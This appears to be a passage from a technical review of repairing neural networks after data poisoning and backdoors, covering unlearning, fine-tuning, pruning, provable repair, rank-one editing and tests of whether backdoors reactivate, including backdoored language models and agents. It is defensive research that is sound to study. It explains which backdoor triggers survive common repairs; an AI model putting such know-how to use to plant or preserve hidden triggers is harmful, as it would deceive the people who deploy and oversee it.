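This agrees with the earlier trigger example, in which the widest margin requires $w_t = 2w_c$ however many poisoned samples there are. It also agrees with the evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data. Finding most of the poisoned samples may therefore do very little to repair the network.

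A network may learn a spurious pattern from even fewer samples. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added patterns to a few training images of one class, leaving the labels correct. They then measured the share of test images for which adding the same pattern raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1. For one pattern of random noise, this share rose markedly with only one to three altered images among at least 50,000. A rise of 0.1 need not change the network's answer, so this effect is weaker than a working backdoor. The correlation remained after they used deletion methods to remove the influence of all the altered images.

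In Goel and colleagues' comparison, selective synaptic dampening (SSD) did much better on the trigger. It measures how sensitive the loss is to each weight on the identified samples and on the rest, then shrinks the weights for which the ratio of the first to the second is unusually high. It does not train on the remaining data. With only 50 of the 500 poisoned images identified, SSD restored correct answers on images with the trigger. It took 1.8 minutes, compared with about 50 for retraining, but it needed careful tuning and lowered accuracy on unaffected CIFAR-10 images by 8.9 points, from 90.5%.

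SSD failed completely on another kind of corruption, in which the researchers swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. Retraining worked steadily better as they identified more of the wrong labels. The trigger's effect seems to depend on a few weights, some with sensitivity ratios of around 800. In the cat and dog test no ratio reached 200, which suggests that the effect of the swapped labels is spread across many weights.

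*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024), a later method that builds on SSD, gradually changes more weights until the network stops giving the attacker's label to most of the identified samples. It corrected 93.7% of the poisoning on average, compared with 83.4% for SSD and 40.7% for retraining. The average loss of accuracy fell from 5.68 to 1.41 points.

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) explains the mixed results by how much the corrupted samples have in common. Random wrong labels share no pattern, so missing one does little harm beyond that sample. Samples with a trigger all contain the same link between trigger and label, and a retrained network can learn it again from the few that remain. Potion works well on triggers but fails on random wrong labels, because there is no small group of weights for it to shrink.

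Their own method, REM, assumes that some corrupted samples will remain. It adds new units to the network and erases what it can of the corrupted samples' influence from the old ones. It then trains the network further, so that what the network learns from corrupted samples goes into the new units, and removes or switches off those units. The researchers tested REM on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, with between 10% and 100% of the corrupted samples identified. Of the methods they compared, only REM performed well on all three kinds of corruption. It still needs some identified corrupted samples and access to the training set.

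In all these tests, the identified samples are a random subset of the corrupted ones. In practice, a search may find the most obvious triggers and miss the faint ones, which would make the known samples unrepresentative of the rest.

### When the repairer finds them all

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave eight unlearning methods every poisoned sample and up to 10% of the compute used for the original training. They tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and GPT-2, a small language model, on film reviews. None matched retraining against every attack.

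The table shows results for an attack intended to lower accuracy on all ordinary images.

| Repair of the CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy with 750 poisoned images | Accuracy with 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.67% | 69.62% |
| More training on the remaining images | 87.71% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | 84.15% |
| More training of the last layers only | 71.20% | 63.80% |
| New last layers | 49.90% | 43.26% |
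| Gradient ascent | 10% | 10% |
| Retraining without the poisoned images | 89.24% | 89.24% |

SCRUB trains the network to move away from its old answers on the poisoned samples and stay close to them on the rest. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the poisoned samples, which here left the network no more accurate than guessing. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe SCRUB as failing against this attack, although their figures show a large recovery. More training on the remaining images came within three points of retraining.

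The same method usually failed against attacks aimed at particular inputs. In one such attack, faint changes to 750 correctly labelled images caused the network to misclassify a chosen test image. Gradient ascent helped against this attack on the image network but not against a trigger word in GPT-2.

The team also developed a test for traces that do not affect accuracy. They added random noise $\xi_z$ of strength $\varepsilon$ to some training images and kept a record of it. After the unlearning, they computed

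$$I_z = \frac{\langle g_z,\, \xi_z\rangle}{\varepsilon\,\lVert g_z\rVert}$$

where $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the original image. If the network had never seen the noise, these values would average zero. None of the methods completely removed the connection, although a standard privacy test had suggested that most of them worked.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. Poisoned samples may move the weights further than clean samples do, so undoing the change takes more steps than the budget allows. The change may also lie at right angles to the directions in which clean samples move the weights. Experiments with linear models support both, but these models have a single best solution, unlike the networks in the main tests.

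The trigger example shows how the right-angle problem arises. Suppose a repairer deletes every poisoned sample and continues training from $w_c = 5$ and $w_t = 10$. The remaining samples have no effect on $w_t$, so it stays at 10, whereas retraining from zero would leave it at zero. Deleting the samples does not undo their effect on the weights. To change $w_t$, the repairer needs either samples that contain the trigger or a penalty on large weights.

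The failures here are consistent with SSD's success in Goel and colleagues' work, because the attacks differed. Goel and colleagues used a visible patch with changed labels, while Pawelczyk and colleagues' image attacks used faint perturbations with correct labels, which may affect more of the weights. *MUBox* (2025) also reports that the effectiveness of unlearning varies greatly with the type and setting of the attack, even when the repairer knows all the poisoned samples.

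### Certificates, and repair without the training data

Pawelczyk and colleagues call for careful testing or provable guarantees. *PRUNE*, by Li and colleagues, offers a guarantee, but it was designed for privacy. It applies to networks whose final layers use ReLU units. These layers divide their inputs into regions within which the output is a linear function of the input. To unlearn one sample, PRUNE adds a small "patch network" that is active only in that sample's region and changes the answer there to a randomly chosen wrong class. The theorem guarantees that the network's answer changes on the deleted sample and stays the same on all the other training data.

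This guarantee could hinder repair. If a search finds one poisoned stop sign but misses the others, the theorem means that the network's wrong answers on the missed ones will stay the same. New photographs of signs with yellow squares will probably fall in other regions, where the patch network has no effect. For a benign lesion with a coloured patch, the network's answer is already correct, so changing it would create an error. PRUNE can handle larger groups by repeatedly unlearning representative samples, but its certificate covers the network's answers on particular inputs, not whether the network has stopped using a feature.

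Another approach does without the original data. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, start with a small set of new samples that show the suspected corruption. They briefly train the network on these samples to strengthen the fault, then subtract a multiple of the resulting change from the original weights:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \hat\theta - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{proxy}} - \hat\theta)$$

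Here $\theta_{\text{proxy}}$ is the weights after the brief training and $\alpha$ sets how much to subtract. A repairer could make such samples by adding yellow squares to photographs of stop signs and labelling them "speed limit". The repairer doesn't have to find the original poisoned images, but the new samples must resemble them closely enough to strengthen the same fault.

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes retraining as an inadequate standard when unidentified corrupted samples may remain. Some methods can now remove a simple trigger after an incomplete search for them, but there is no general guarantee that they will.

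### Erasing does not supply the core feature

Even exact erasure can leave a network without a good way to classify its inputs. In the Waterbirds dataset, the spurious correlation comes from the 4,555 images in which the bird matches its background. Removing them all would leave 184 land birds on water and 56 water birds on land. The background would still predict every label, but in reverse, so a retrained network could learn the opposite shortcut.

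Removing just enough images to balance the groups avoids this, but it would leave only 224 images, because the smallest group has 56. That might be enough for a pretrained network, but probably not for one that starts from random weights.

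## Does further training on clean samples repair it?

Fine-tuning on clean samples is the easiest repair to try because it requires neither the original training set nor a list of corrupted samples. It often fails against a trigger, and the two-feature classifier with a trigger shows why.

### Why clean samples can leave a trigger alone

The classifier's score is $f = w_c c + w_t t$, where $c$ is the core feature and $t$ the trigger. For a sample with label $y$ and margin $m$, the gradients of the loss are

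$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c} = -\frac{y\,c}{1+e^{m}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = -\frac{y\,t}{1+e^{m}}$$

Every clean sample has $t = 0$, so the gradient for the trigger's weight is zero, and $w_t$ stays at 10 no matter how many clean samples the repairer trains on.

Further training on clean samples can still increase the core feature's weight $w_c$, and the attack fails once $w_c$ exceeds $w_t$. But the classifier already gets clean samples right with a margin of 5, so each step hardly changes $w_c$. With a step size of 1, raising $w_c$ from 0 to 5 takes about 150 steps on clean samples, and raising it from 5 to 10 takes about 22,000.

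Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

$$w_t \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. Clean samples keep pushing $w_c$ back up but have no effect on $w_t$, so decay would eventually remove the trigger, but slowly. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, an unused weight takes about 69,000 steps to halve.

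In real networks, the trigger is seldom so separate from everything else. Suppose one unit responds to both an ordinary feature $s$ and the trigger, with the output $h = \max(0,\, as + bt)$, and the next layer multiplies $h$ by a weight $v$. On a clean input, the gradient for $b$ is still zero, but the gradient for $v$ is not, because $s$ activates the unit. Any change to $v$ also changes the trigger's contribution, $vbt$. Training on clean samples moves $v$ in whichever direction lowers the loss on those samples, which could weaken the trigger or strengthen it.

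### Pruning silent units

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) made the zero-gradient argument for real networks, where they had seen some units respond only to triggered inputs. To remove such units, they ran clean inputs through the network, recorded each unit's average activation in the last convolutional layer, and deleted units, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy had dropped by about 4 percentage points. They then fine-tuned the remaining network. The method assumes that the backdoor lies in units that clean inputs don't activate.

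An attacker who expects pruning can train the network so that clean and triggered inputs activate the same units. In a face recogniser with such a backdoor, pruning alone did not stop the trigger until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. Fine-tuning should work better, because clean samples activate the units that the backdoor uses. The table gives attack success rates for both kinds of backdoor. For the road signs, any wrong answer counts as a success, and the rate is the share of clean accuracy that the trigger removes.

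| Network and backdoor | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, shared units | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits, ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Spoken digits, shared units | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Road signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Road signs, shared units | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The argument explains only some of these results. Sharing units made the road-sign backdoor much easier to remove by fine-tuning, as predicted, but it did not have this effect on the spoken-digit backdoor. Fine-tuning also completely removed the ordinary face backdoor, even though clean faces barely activated its units.

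The assumption behind pruning, that clean inputs leave the backdoor units inactive, can fail even when the attacker doesn't try to defeat it. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) reports that when the same face backdoor, with sunglasses as the trigger, was trained under different settings, clean faces also activated the backdoor units and fine-pruning failed.

### Guided fine-tuning

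Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, use two copies of the network with the backdoor. They fine-tune one copy on clean samples and call it the teacher. They then train the other copy, the student, on the same samples while making its internal responses resemble the teacher's. For each layer they compute an attention map $A$, which adds up the squared activations at each location in the image, and they penalise the difference between the two maps:

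$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NAD}} = \left\lVert \frac{A_{\text{teacher}}}{\lVert A_{\text{teacher}}\rVert_2} - \frac{A_{\text{student}}}{\lVert A_{\text{student}}\rVert_2} \right\rVert_2$$

The method, NAD, assumes that fine-tuning has already weakened the backdoor in the teacher. Its penalty uses only clean images, so it too can change the network's response to the trigger only through weights that help process clean images.

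Li and colleagues tested six attacks on a small residual network, five with CIFAR-10 and one with German road signs. They gave each repair method 5% of the clean training data (2,500 images for CIFAR-10). Attack success rates averaged 99.0% before repair, 37.4% after fine-tuning, 67.0% after fine-pruning and 7.2% after neural attention distillation (NAD). All three methods reduced accuracy on clean images from 83.5% to between 80.5% and 80.8%. Li and colleagues set the strength of NAD's penalty separately for each attack, which someone who did not know the attack could not do.

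Plain fine-tuning did better here than the zero-gradient argument suggests. The fine-tuning lasted only about 400 steps on CIFAR-10, far too few for weight decay to matter. The researchers think their image augmentation may have helped. For example, random cropping adds black borders to the training images, and these may resemble a black-and-white patch trigger closely enough for the network to unlearn it.

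Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, try to activate the backdoor without knowing the trigger. They search for small changes to the weights and biases that raise the loss on clean samples as much as possible. In a network with a backdoor, such changes tend to push clean images towards the attacker's label. The fine-tuning then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}\bigl(f(x;\,w,\,b),\,y\bigr) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(f(x;\,(1+\delta)w,\,(1+\xi)b),\,y\bigr)$$

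where $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the changes, as fractions of each unit's weights and bias. This would achieve nothing in the two-feature classifier, where any multiple of $w_t$ is still multiplied by a trigger value of zero. BAN assumes that small changes to the weights can set off the backdoor on clean inputs.

They tested it on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, again with 5% clean data.

| Trigger | No repair | Fine-tuning | BAN |
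|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99.4% | 87.8% | 2.0% |
| Blended image | 100% | 99.99% | 4.1% |
| Slight warping of the image | 99.4% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| A different pattern for each image | 97.9% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Reduced range of colours | 99.9% | 4.5% | 2.6% |

Plain fine-tuning removed three of the five backdoors without deliberately activating any of them. The patch backdoor remained much more effective than in the NAD experiments, where fine-tuning cut its success rate to 17.2%. The networks differed, and so did the initial step size, which was 0.1 for NAD and 0.005 here. A weak result for plain fine-tuning may therefore be partly due to the small step size.

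Other studies also trace the problem to weights that barely move. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) found that plain fine-tuning barely changed the size of the units' weights, and suggests that the network already fits clean samples too well to need larger changes. More data may not help. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024), fine-tuning on every available clean sample steadily lowered the loss on clean images but left the network in a region where the backdoor still worked. Deliberately moving the weights away from their starting point helped. *PBP* (2024) reports that malware classifiers often returned to the backdoored behaviour during clean fine-tuning, so its method first disrupts the units that seem most important to the backdoor.

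### Triggered samples with their correct labels

A repairer who knows the trigger can add it to clean images, keep the correct labels and fine-tune on the result. In the two-feature classifier, a triggered sample from class −1 has the margin $w_c - w_t = 5 - 10 = -5$. Its loss is high, so the first gradient step of size 1 lowers $w_t$ and raises $w_c$ by almost 1 each. Three steps are enough to classify the sample correctly, whereas training on clean samples takes about 22,000.

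In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) added the real trigger to 10% of the clean images they used for tuning, a method they call exact purification. On a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, this reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 99.1% to 1.3% and clean accuracy from 94.6% to 93.5%.

A triggered image and its original form a clean-corrupted pair, so this repair depends on having the right corrupted samples. Someone who does not know the trigger can try to reconstruct it by searching for a pattern that makes the network misclassify clean images. Min and colleagues found that training on reconstructed triggers also produced low attack success rates at first, but the repair was much less durable.

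### What the network forgets

Fine-tuning on a small set can also damage abilities that the network learned from a larger one, an effect that Sotoudeh and Thakur call drawdown. In the BAN experiments, plain fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.4 points. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it lowered average accuracy from 77.4% to 69.2%, and BAN lowered it to 71.6%. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) attributes such losses to overfitting, because a few samples do not cover the full range of the training data. Its method tunes only one layer to limit the damage.

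Someone repairing a network can try other step sizes and training times, but they have no way to prove with gradient descent that no better setting exists. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore developed a method that computes the smallest change to one layer that is enough to make the repair.

### Provable repair

Changing a weight in a ReLU network has two effects. It alters the linear function that the network computes within each region of inputs, and it moves the boundaries between regions. Together these effects make the output depend on the weight in a complicated way. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate them by using two copies of the network. One copy determines which units are active, and the other computes the output. If they change only one layer of the copy that computes the output, the boundaries stay where they are and the new output is

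$$N'(x) = N(x) + J_x\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ lists the changes to the weights and $J_x$ is a matrix of fixed numbers for the input $x$. Finding the smallest $\Delta$ that gives every listed input an acceptable output is then a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly.

Their example is a tiny network that outputs −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The repair must bring the first output between −1 and −0.8, and the second between −0.2 and 0. After changes to three weights, the outputs are

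$$-0.5 - 0.5\Delta_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -1 - 1.5\Delta_2 + 1.5\Delta_3 + \Delta_4$$

The smallest total change is $\Delta_2 = 0.6$, $\Delta_3 \approx 1.13$ and $\Delta_4 = 0$, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2.

The guarantee covers the answers on the listed inputs and the size of the weight change, but doesn't limit how many other answers change. To repair a backdoor this way, the list would also have to include triggered inputs with their correct labels, so the method needs corrupted samples as much as exact purification does.

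For ReLU networks, the method can also cover infinitely many inputs, such as every amount of fog between a clear digit and a foggy one. It could likewise cover every strength of a trigger between a clean image and its corrupted version. Higher-dimensional regions are much harder. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) notes that these methods check the corners of a region, whose number grows exponentially with its dimensions. A 16-dimensional box has 65,536 corners, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one earlier method needed more than a billion coefficients, 10,000 seconds and 200 gigabytes of memory for a 16-dimensional repair.

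Ma and colleagues avoid the corners by calculating upper and lower bounds on the network's output across a region. They find a box of internal features that the later layers classify correctly, adjust the earlier layers until the faulty inputs fall inside it, and split any region they cannot yet verify. For lists of individual inputs, their method was 5 to 2,000 times faster than earlier provable repairs. In another test, it corrected all 36 safety violations, while the best earlier method corrected eight. Such bounds can still verify only networks of up to about 100,000 units.

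Chi and colleagues leave the original network unchanged and add a small network for each region they repair. These regions contain only slight perturbations of known images, so the guarantee would not cover a yellow square on a new stop sign.

Usman and colleagues used constraint solving to repair one layer for one class at a time and then combined the results, giving up some generality for speed. This improved accuracy on poisoned images by up to 45.56 points. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, still describe formal methods as hard to scale. Their method searches for better weights in the units that seem most responsible for the fault, without a guarantee, and usually loses less than 2% accuracy. For backdoors, they locate those units by comparing the faulty network with a clean one, but someone who has a clean network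 may not need to repair the faulty one.

### Does the backdoor come back?

A low attack success rate does not prove that a repair has removed the backdoor. Min and colleagues briefly trained repaired networks on data that included a few poisoned samples. The same training barely affected a network that had never had the backdoor, so a large rise in the success rate on a repaired network suggests that some of the backdoor remained after the repair. The table shows their results averaged over four attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training images poisoned.

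| Network | Success rate after repair | After a little further training |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the backdoor | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Pruning of units sensitive to weight changes (ANP) | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| Fine-tuning against simulated triggers (I-BAU) | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning (FT-SAM) | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| Fine-tuning that shifts the last layer (FST) | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| Fine-tuning on reconstructed triggers (BTI) | 1.5% | 92.1% |
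| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |

They call the protection in the five middle rows superficial. They also found that altered inputs could reactivate backdoors without changing the weights, raising success rates by 66 points on average.

To explain the difference, they examined weighted averages of the original and repaired networks:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_{\text{backdoored}} + t\,W_{\text{repaired}}$$

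For the five ordinary repairs, the backdoor's success rate rose above 20% once more than half of the average came from the backdoored network. With exact purification, it stayed at or below 2% until that share passed 80%. The ordinary repairs had stopped closer to the backdoored weights. Min and colleagues then developed path-aware minimisation (PAM), which calculates each update at a point part of the way back towards the backdoored weights. PAM uses reconstructed triggers, but the backdoor's success rate after the further training averaged only 4.6%.

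*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the responses of backdoor-related units inside the network before and after repair. The responses remain similar even when the attack success rate is low. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) later tested PAM on a vision transformer, a different kind of image network. PAM held up against several common triggers but not against three others, including Narcissus. The paper's own method did best, with an average attack success rate of 12.5% after reactivation, and the other defences it tested failed.

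### Language models

Clean training can repair language models if there is enough of it, as Souly and colleagues found with 100,000 clean samples. Fine-tuning for another purpose may do less. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model that reveals its hidden instructions when the input reaches a certain length. After the model was fine-tuned to classify news articles, an unrelated task, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so an ordinary test would not have revealed it.

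Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, looked for the backdoor in models that answer questions about images by comparing the weight changes from poisoned and clean fine-tuning. Most of the main directions of change were nearly the same, but in each of six attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B, one direction was almost at right angles to the clean ones. Removing it reduced the attack's success rate to zero. Further fine-tuning on clean data and three pruning methods each left at least 93% of the squared size of the change along such directions. This is expected from the zero-gradient argument for weights that clean samples do not use.

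One repair method is to plant a harmless backdoor with a known trigger, in the hope of displacing the unknown one, and then train the model to ignore the known trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that planting erased about 56% of the original backdoors in 115 experiments, and the second step removed nearly all the rest. When a model had up to four backdoors, planting erased only about 36%.

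In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), this approach failed on a model that retrieves documents for a search agent. The planted backdoor's success rate rose to 100% and then fell to zero as intended, but the original backdoor survived. Fine-tuning the retriever on 27,500 clean samples, with or without pruning, also left a large gap between its performance on ordinary and triggered queries.

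## How does editing a single layer correct the response to the feature?

Clean samples do not activate a trigger, so fine-tuning on them can leave it in place. Editing uses a corrupted sample directly. The repairer records the internal signal that the trigger produces at one layer, then treats that layer as a memory to calculate how to change its weights and correct the response.

### Keys and values

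Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, describe the input to a layer as a key $k$ and the output as the value $v$ that the layer's weight matrix $W$ stores under that key:

$$v = Wk$$

In a convolutional layer, a key is the list of numbers that arrives from the previous layer at one location in the image. Keys from similar parts of different images tend to be similar. Changing the value stored under one key therefore also changes the layer's response to other images with similar parts, so the repair can generalise.

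If all the keys had length 1 and were at right angles to each other, the matrix could store each key-value pair exactly, as the sum of the products $v_i k_i^\top$. But a layer that receives 512 numbers per location can have at most 512 such keys, and a trained network processes millions of keys that overlap. Changing the value for one key therefore changes the values for others, and the aim is to keep those changes small.

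### Deriving the update

Suppose that the key $k^*$ should give a new value $v^*$. Of all the matrices $W'$ that achieve this, the best is the one that changes the layer's output least on the existing keys $k_1, k_2, \ldots$:

$$\min_{W'} \sum_i \lVert W'k_i - Wk_i\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad W'k^* = v^*$$

The standard method for a minimum under a constraint introduces a vector of unknown multipliers, $\Lambda$, and gives the condition

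$$(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k^{*\top}, \qquad C = KK^\top = \sum_i k_i k_i^\top$$

where the columns of $K$ are the existing keys. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of $C$ gives the update:

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top$$

The constraint $W'k^* = v^*$ then fixes $\Lambda$. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, who used the method to change facts in language models, give the solution as

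$$\Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}$$

The numerator is the difference between the value the layer should produce and the one it produces now. The change to $W$ is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, which is a rank-one matrix, hence the name rank-one editing. The matrix $C$ summarises the existing keys, with large entries for features that are often active. Multiplying $k^*$ by $C^{-1}$ shrinks those common features and leaves mostly what is unusual about the new key.

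### A worked example

The two-feature classifier with a trigger is a layer with one output, and its weights are $W = (5, 10)$. Its keys have the form $(c, t)$, where $c$ is the core feature and $t$ is 1 when the trigger is present. Take 100 training keys. Of these, 99 are clean, either $(1, 0)$ or $(-1, 0)$, and one is corrupted, $(-1, 1)$. Adding up their products gives

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & -1 \\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \frac{1}{99}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 100\end{pmatrix}$$

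The corrupted sample supplies the key $k^* = (-1, 1)$, for which the classifier gives a score of $-5 + 10 = 5$, the attacker's label. Its cleansed version is $(-1, 0)$, with a score of $-5$, so $v^* = -5$. Multiplying out, $C^{-1}k^* = (0, 1)$ and $\Lambda = (-5 - 5)/1 = -10$. The edited weights are

$$W' = (5, 10) - 10 \times (0, 1) = (5, 0)$$

The trigger's weight is now zero, and the core feature's weight is unchanged. Without $C$, the smallest weight change that gives the same score on $k^*$ would be parallel to $k^*$ and produce weights of $(10, 5)$.

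| Input | Original weights (5, 10) | Edited without $C$ (10, 5) | Edited with $C$ (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class +1, no trigger | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Class −1, no trigger | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| Class −1, with trigger | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| Class −1, faint core feature ($c = -0.4$), with trigger | 8 | 1 | −2 |

Both edits correct the sample in the third row, but the edit without $C$ doubles the scores of clean inputs and still gets the sample in the last row wrong.

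The edit with $C$ is perfect here because the trigger appears with only one kind of input. If a pattern instead appears equally often with both classes and is in 1% of the inputs, the same calculation gives weights of about $(5.1, 0.1)$. If it is in half of the inputs, the weights are $(8.3, 3.3)$, because the pattern is no longer unusual and $C^{-1}$ does less to separate it from the core feature. A common pattern may therefore be harder to edit out cleanly than a rare trigger.

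### From image generators to classifiers

Bau and colleagues developed the method for networks that generate images. In one test, they repaired a generator that was trained on photographs of churches and had learned to draw watermarks like those on stock photographs. Of 1,000 generated images, 64 had visible text in the middle and 26 at the bottom. A rank-one edit removed all of the text. Switching off the 30 units most closely associated with the text left six watermarks at the bottom, and switching off 60 left four but began to alter the churches.

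Real layers also include non-linear steps, so the formula for $\Lambda$ is no longer exact. Bau and colleagues therefore keep the direction $C^{-1}k^*$ and search for $\Lambda$ by gradient descent.

In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) applied the method to classifiers. They took the key from an altered image and the value from the original. One of their tests used CLIP, a network that matches pictures with written descriptions. A piece of paper with "iPod" written on it made the network classify various household objects as iPods. They pasted the word onto one picture of a can opener, made the second image of the pair by covering the word with a white rectangle, and edited one layer. This corrected every such error in their test set. Fine-tuning on the same image also corrected many errors, but it could make the network associate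 the word with can openers or become worse at recognising real iPods.

In a larger test with artificially altered objects, edits based on three images from one class often cut the errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning on those images usually caused more errors in the other classes than it corrected. Santurkar and colleagues chose the layer by comparing results on a separate set of altered images, which someone with a single corrupted photograph would not have. They rejected any edit that lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 0.25 percentage points.

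### Yang and colleagues' method

Yang and colleagues assign keys and values in the same way, taking the key from the corrupted sample $\tilde{x}$ and the value from its cleansed version $x$. They edit at the level of the whole image, so the repairer does not have to mark where the pattern is.

To choose the layer, they use integrated gradients, an attribution method that follows the network's output as the input changes gradually from one image to another. Here the path runs from the corrupted sample to the cleansed one, through the blends $\hat{x} = \tilde{x} + \alpha(x - \tilde{x})$. The attribution of feature $i$ in layer $l$ is

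$$M_i^l = \bigl(f_l(x)_i - f_l(\tilde{x})_i\bigr)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\hat{x})}{\partial f_l(\hat{x})_i}\,d\alpha$$

A feature's attribution is how much the feature changes when the pattern disappears, multiplied by how strongly the output responds to that feature, averaged along the path. In the worked example, the core feature does not change, so its attribution is zero. The trigger's attribution is $(0 - 1) \times 10 = -10$, which accounts for the whole change in the score from 5 to $-5$.

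Yang and colleagues state that the attributions in each layer add up to the change in the network's output. This is exact only if the layer's features change linearly as the image changes. For example, if a feature equals $\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1 as the image changes, and the output is the square of that feature, the formula gives two thirds although the output changes by 1. The method also approximates the integral with only two steps.

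Equal totals could not rank the layers in any case, so the method combines the attributions with the direction of the edit:

$$\hat{G}_l = \bigl\lVert M^l\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top \bigr\rVert_F$$

The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The paper presents the score as a proxy for how much a small edit to the layer would reduce the difference between the network's outputs on the two images, with a higher score indicating a larger reduction. The proxy is rough because the score also depends on the scale of the layer's inputs and weights. Doubling the inputs and halving the weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged but halves the score.

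The full method, which the paper calls dynamic rectifying, then repeats these steps:

1. Calculate the score for each layer and pick the highest.
2. Edit that layer for a set number of rounds.
3. Measure the remaining difference between the outputs on $x$ and $\tilde{x}$, and the accuracy lost on other data.
4. Keep the edit if the loss is within the budget, and stop when the difference is small enough or the budget runs out.

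The allowed loss of accuracy was 3 percentage points for backdoors, 7 for planted spurious correlations and 5 for the skin photographs. A static version edits only the final layer. The dynamic version can choose a different layer in each round, so it may edit several.

The main claim is that a single cleansed sample can be enough for the repair, but that number includes only the pairs used for the edit. The repair also requires a large set of inputs to calculate $C$ and labelled images to measure the loss of accuracy.

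### What the theory assumes

Santurkar and colleagues wanted to use rank-one editing to teach a network about conditions missing from its training data, such as snow on roads. Yang and colleagues argue that the method is better suited to repair. A network with a backdoor has already processed corrupted samples in training, so their keys can be part of $C$.

They reason that a new key may have a component $r$ that no combination of the existing keys can produce. They call $r$ an out-of-span residual and say that it disrupts what the layer has stored. Their first proposition, rectifiability, states that $r$ vanishes when $K$ includes the corrupted samples' keys. The proof is short because the proposition defines $K$ as a collection that contains $k^*$.

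The supposed harm is less certain. By definition, $r$ is at right angles to every existing key, so changing the weights along $r$ doesn't affect the outputs for those keys. For instance, in the worked example, $C$ without the corrupted key has diagonal entries 99 and 0, so it has no inverse. Adding 0.01 to each diagonal entry, a common remedy, makes it invertible, and the edited weights are then $(5.001, 0.001)$, almost the same as before.

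A real layer may have no residual, because the clean keys alone probably cover nearly every direction. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, while the widest layers of a ResNet-18 receive 512 numbers per location. Including the corrupted samples still helps because it lets the repairer measure how common the pattern's features are and which ordinary features accompany them. Without these samples, the edit would depend on an arbitrary constant or on clean images that barely contain the pattern's features.

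The second proposition, span-aligned control, says that repair does not need a large sample. Its proof assumes that the training objective includes the term

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert k^* - f(x^*; W)\rVert^2$$

and that the total training error goes to zero. No term can be negative, so this one must go to zero as well. The same would be true of any quantity in the objective, and it concerns only the samples in the training set. An ordinary classifier's loss has no such term. The contrast with adaptation is also weaker than it looks. The paper derives a minimum sample size from an upper limit on the error, but an upper limit shows how many samples are sufficient, not how many are necessary. Santurkar and colleagues reduced errors on snowy roads with one artificial example.

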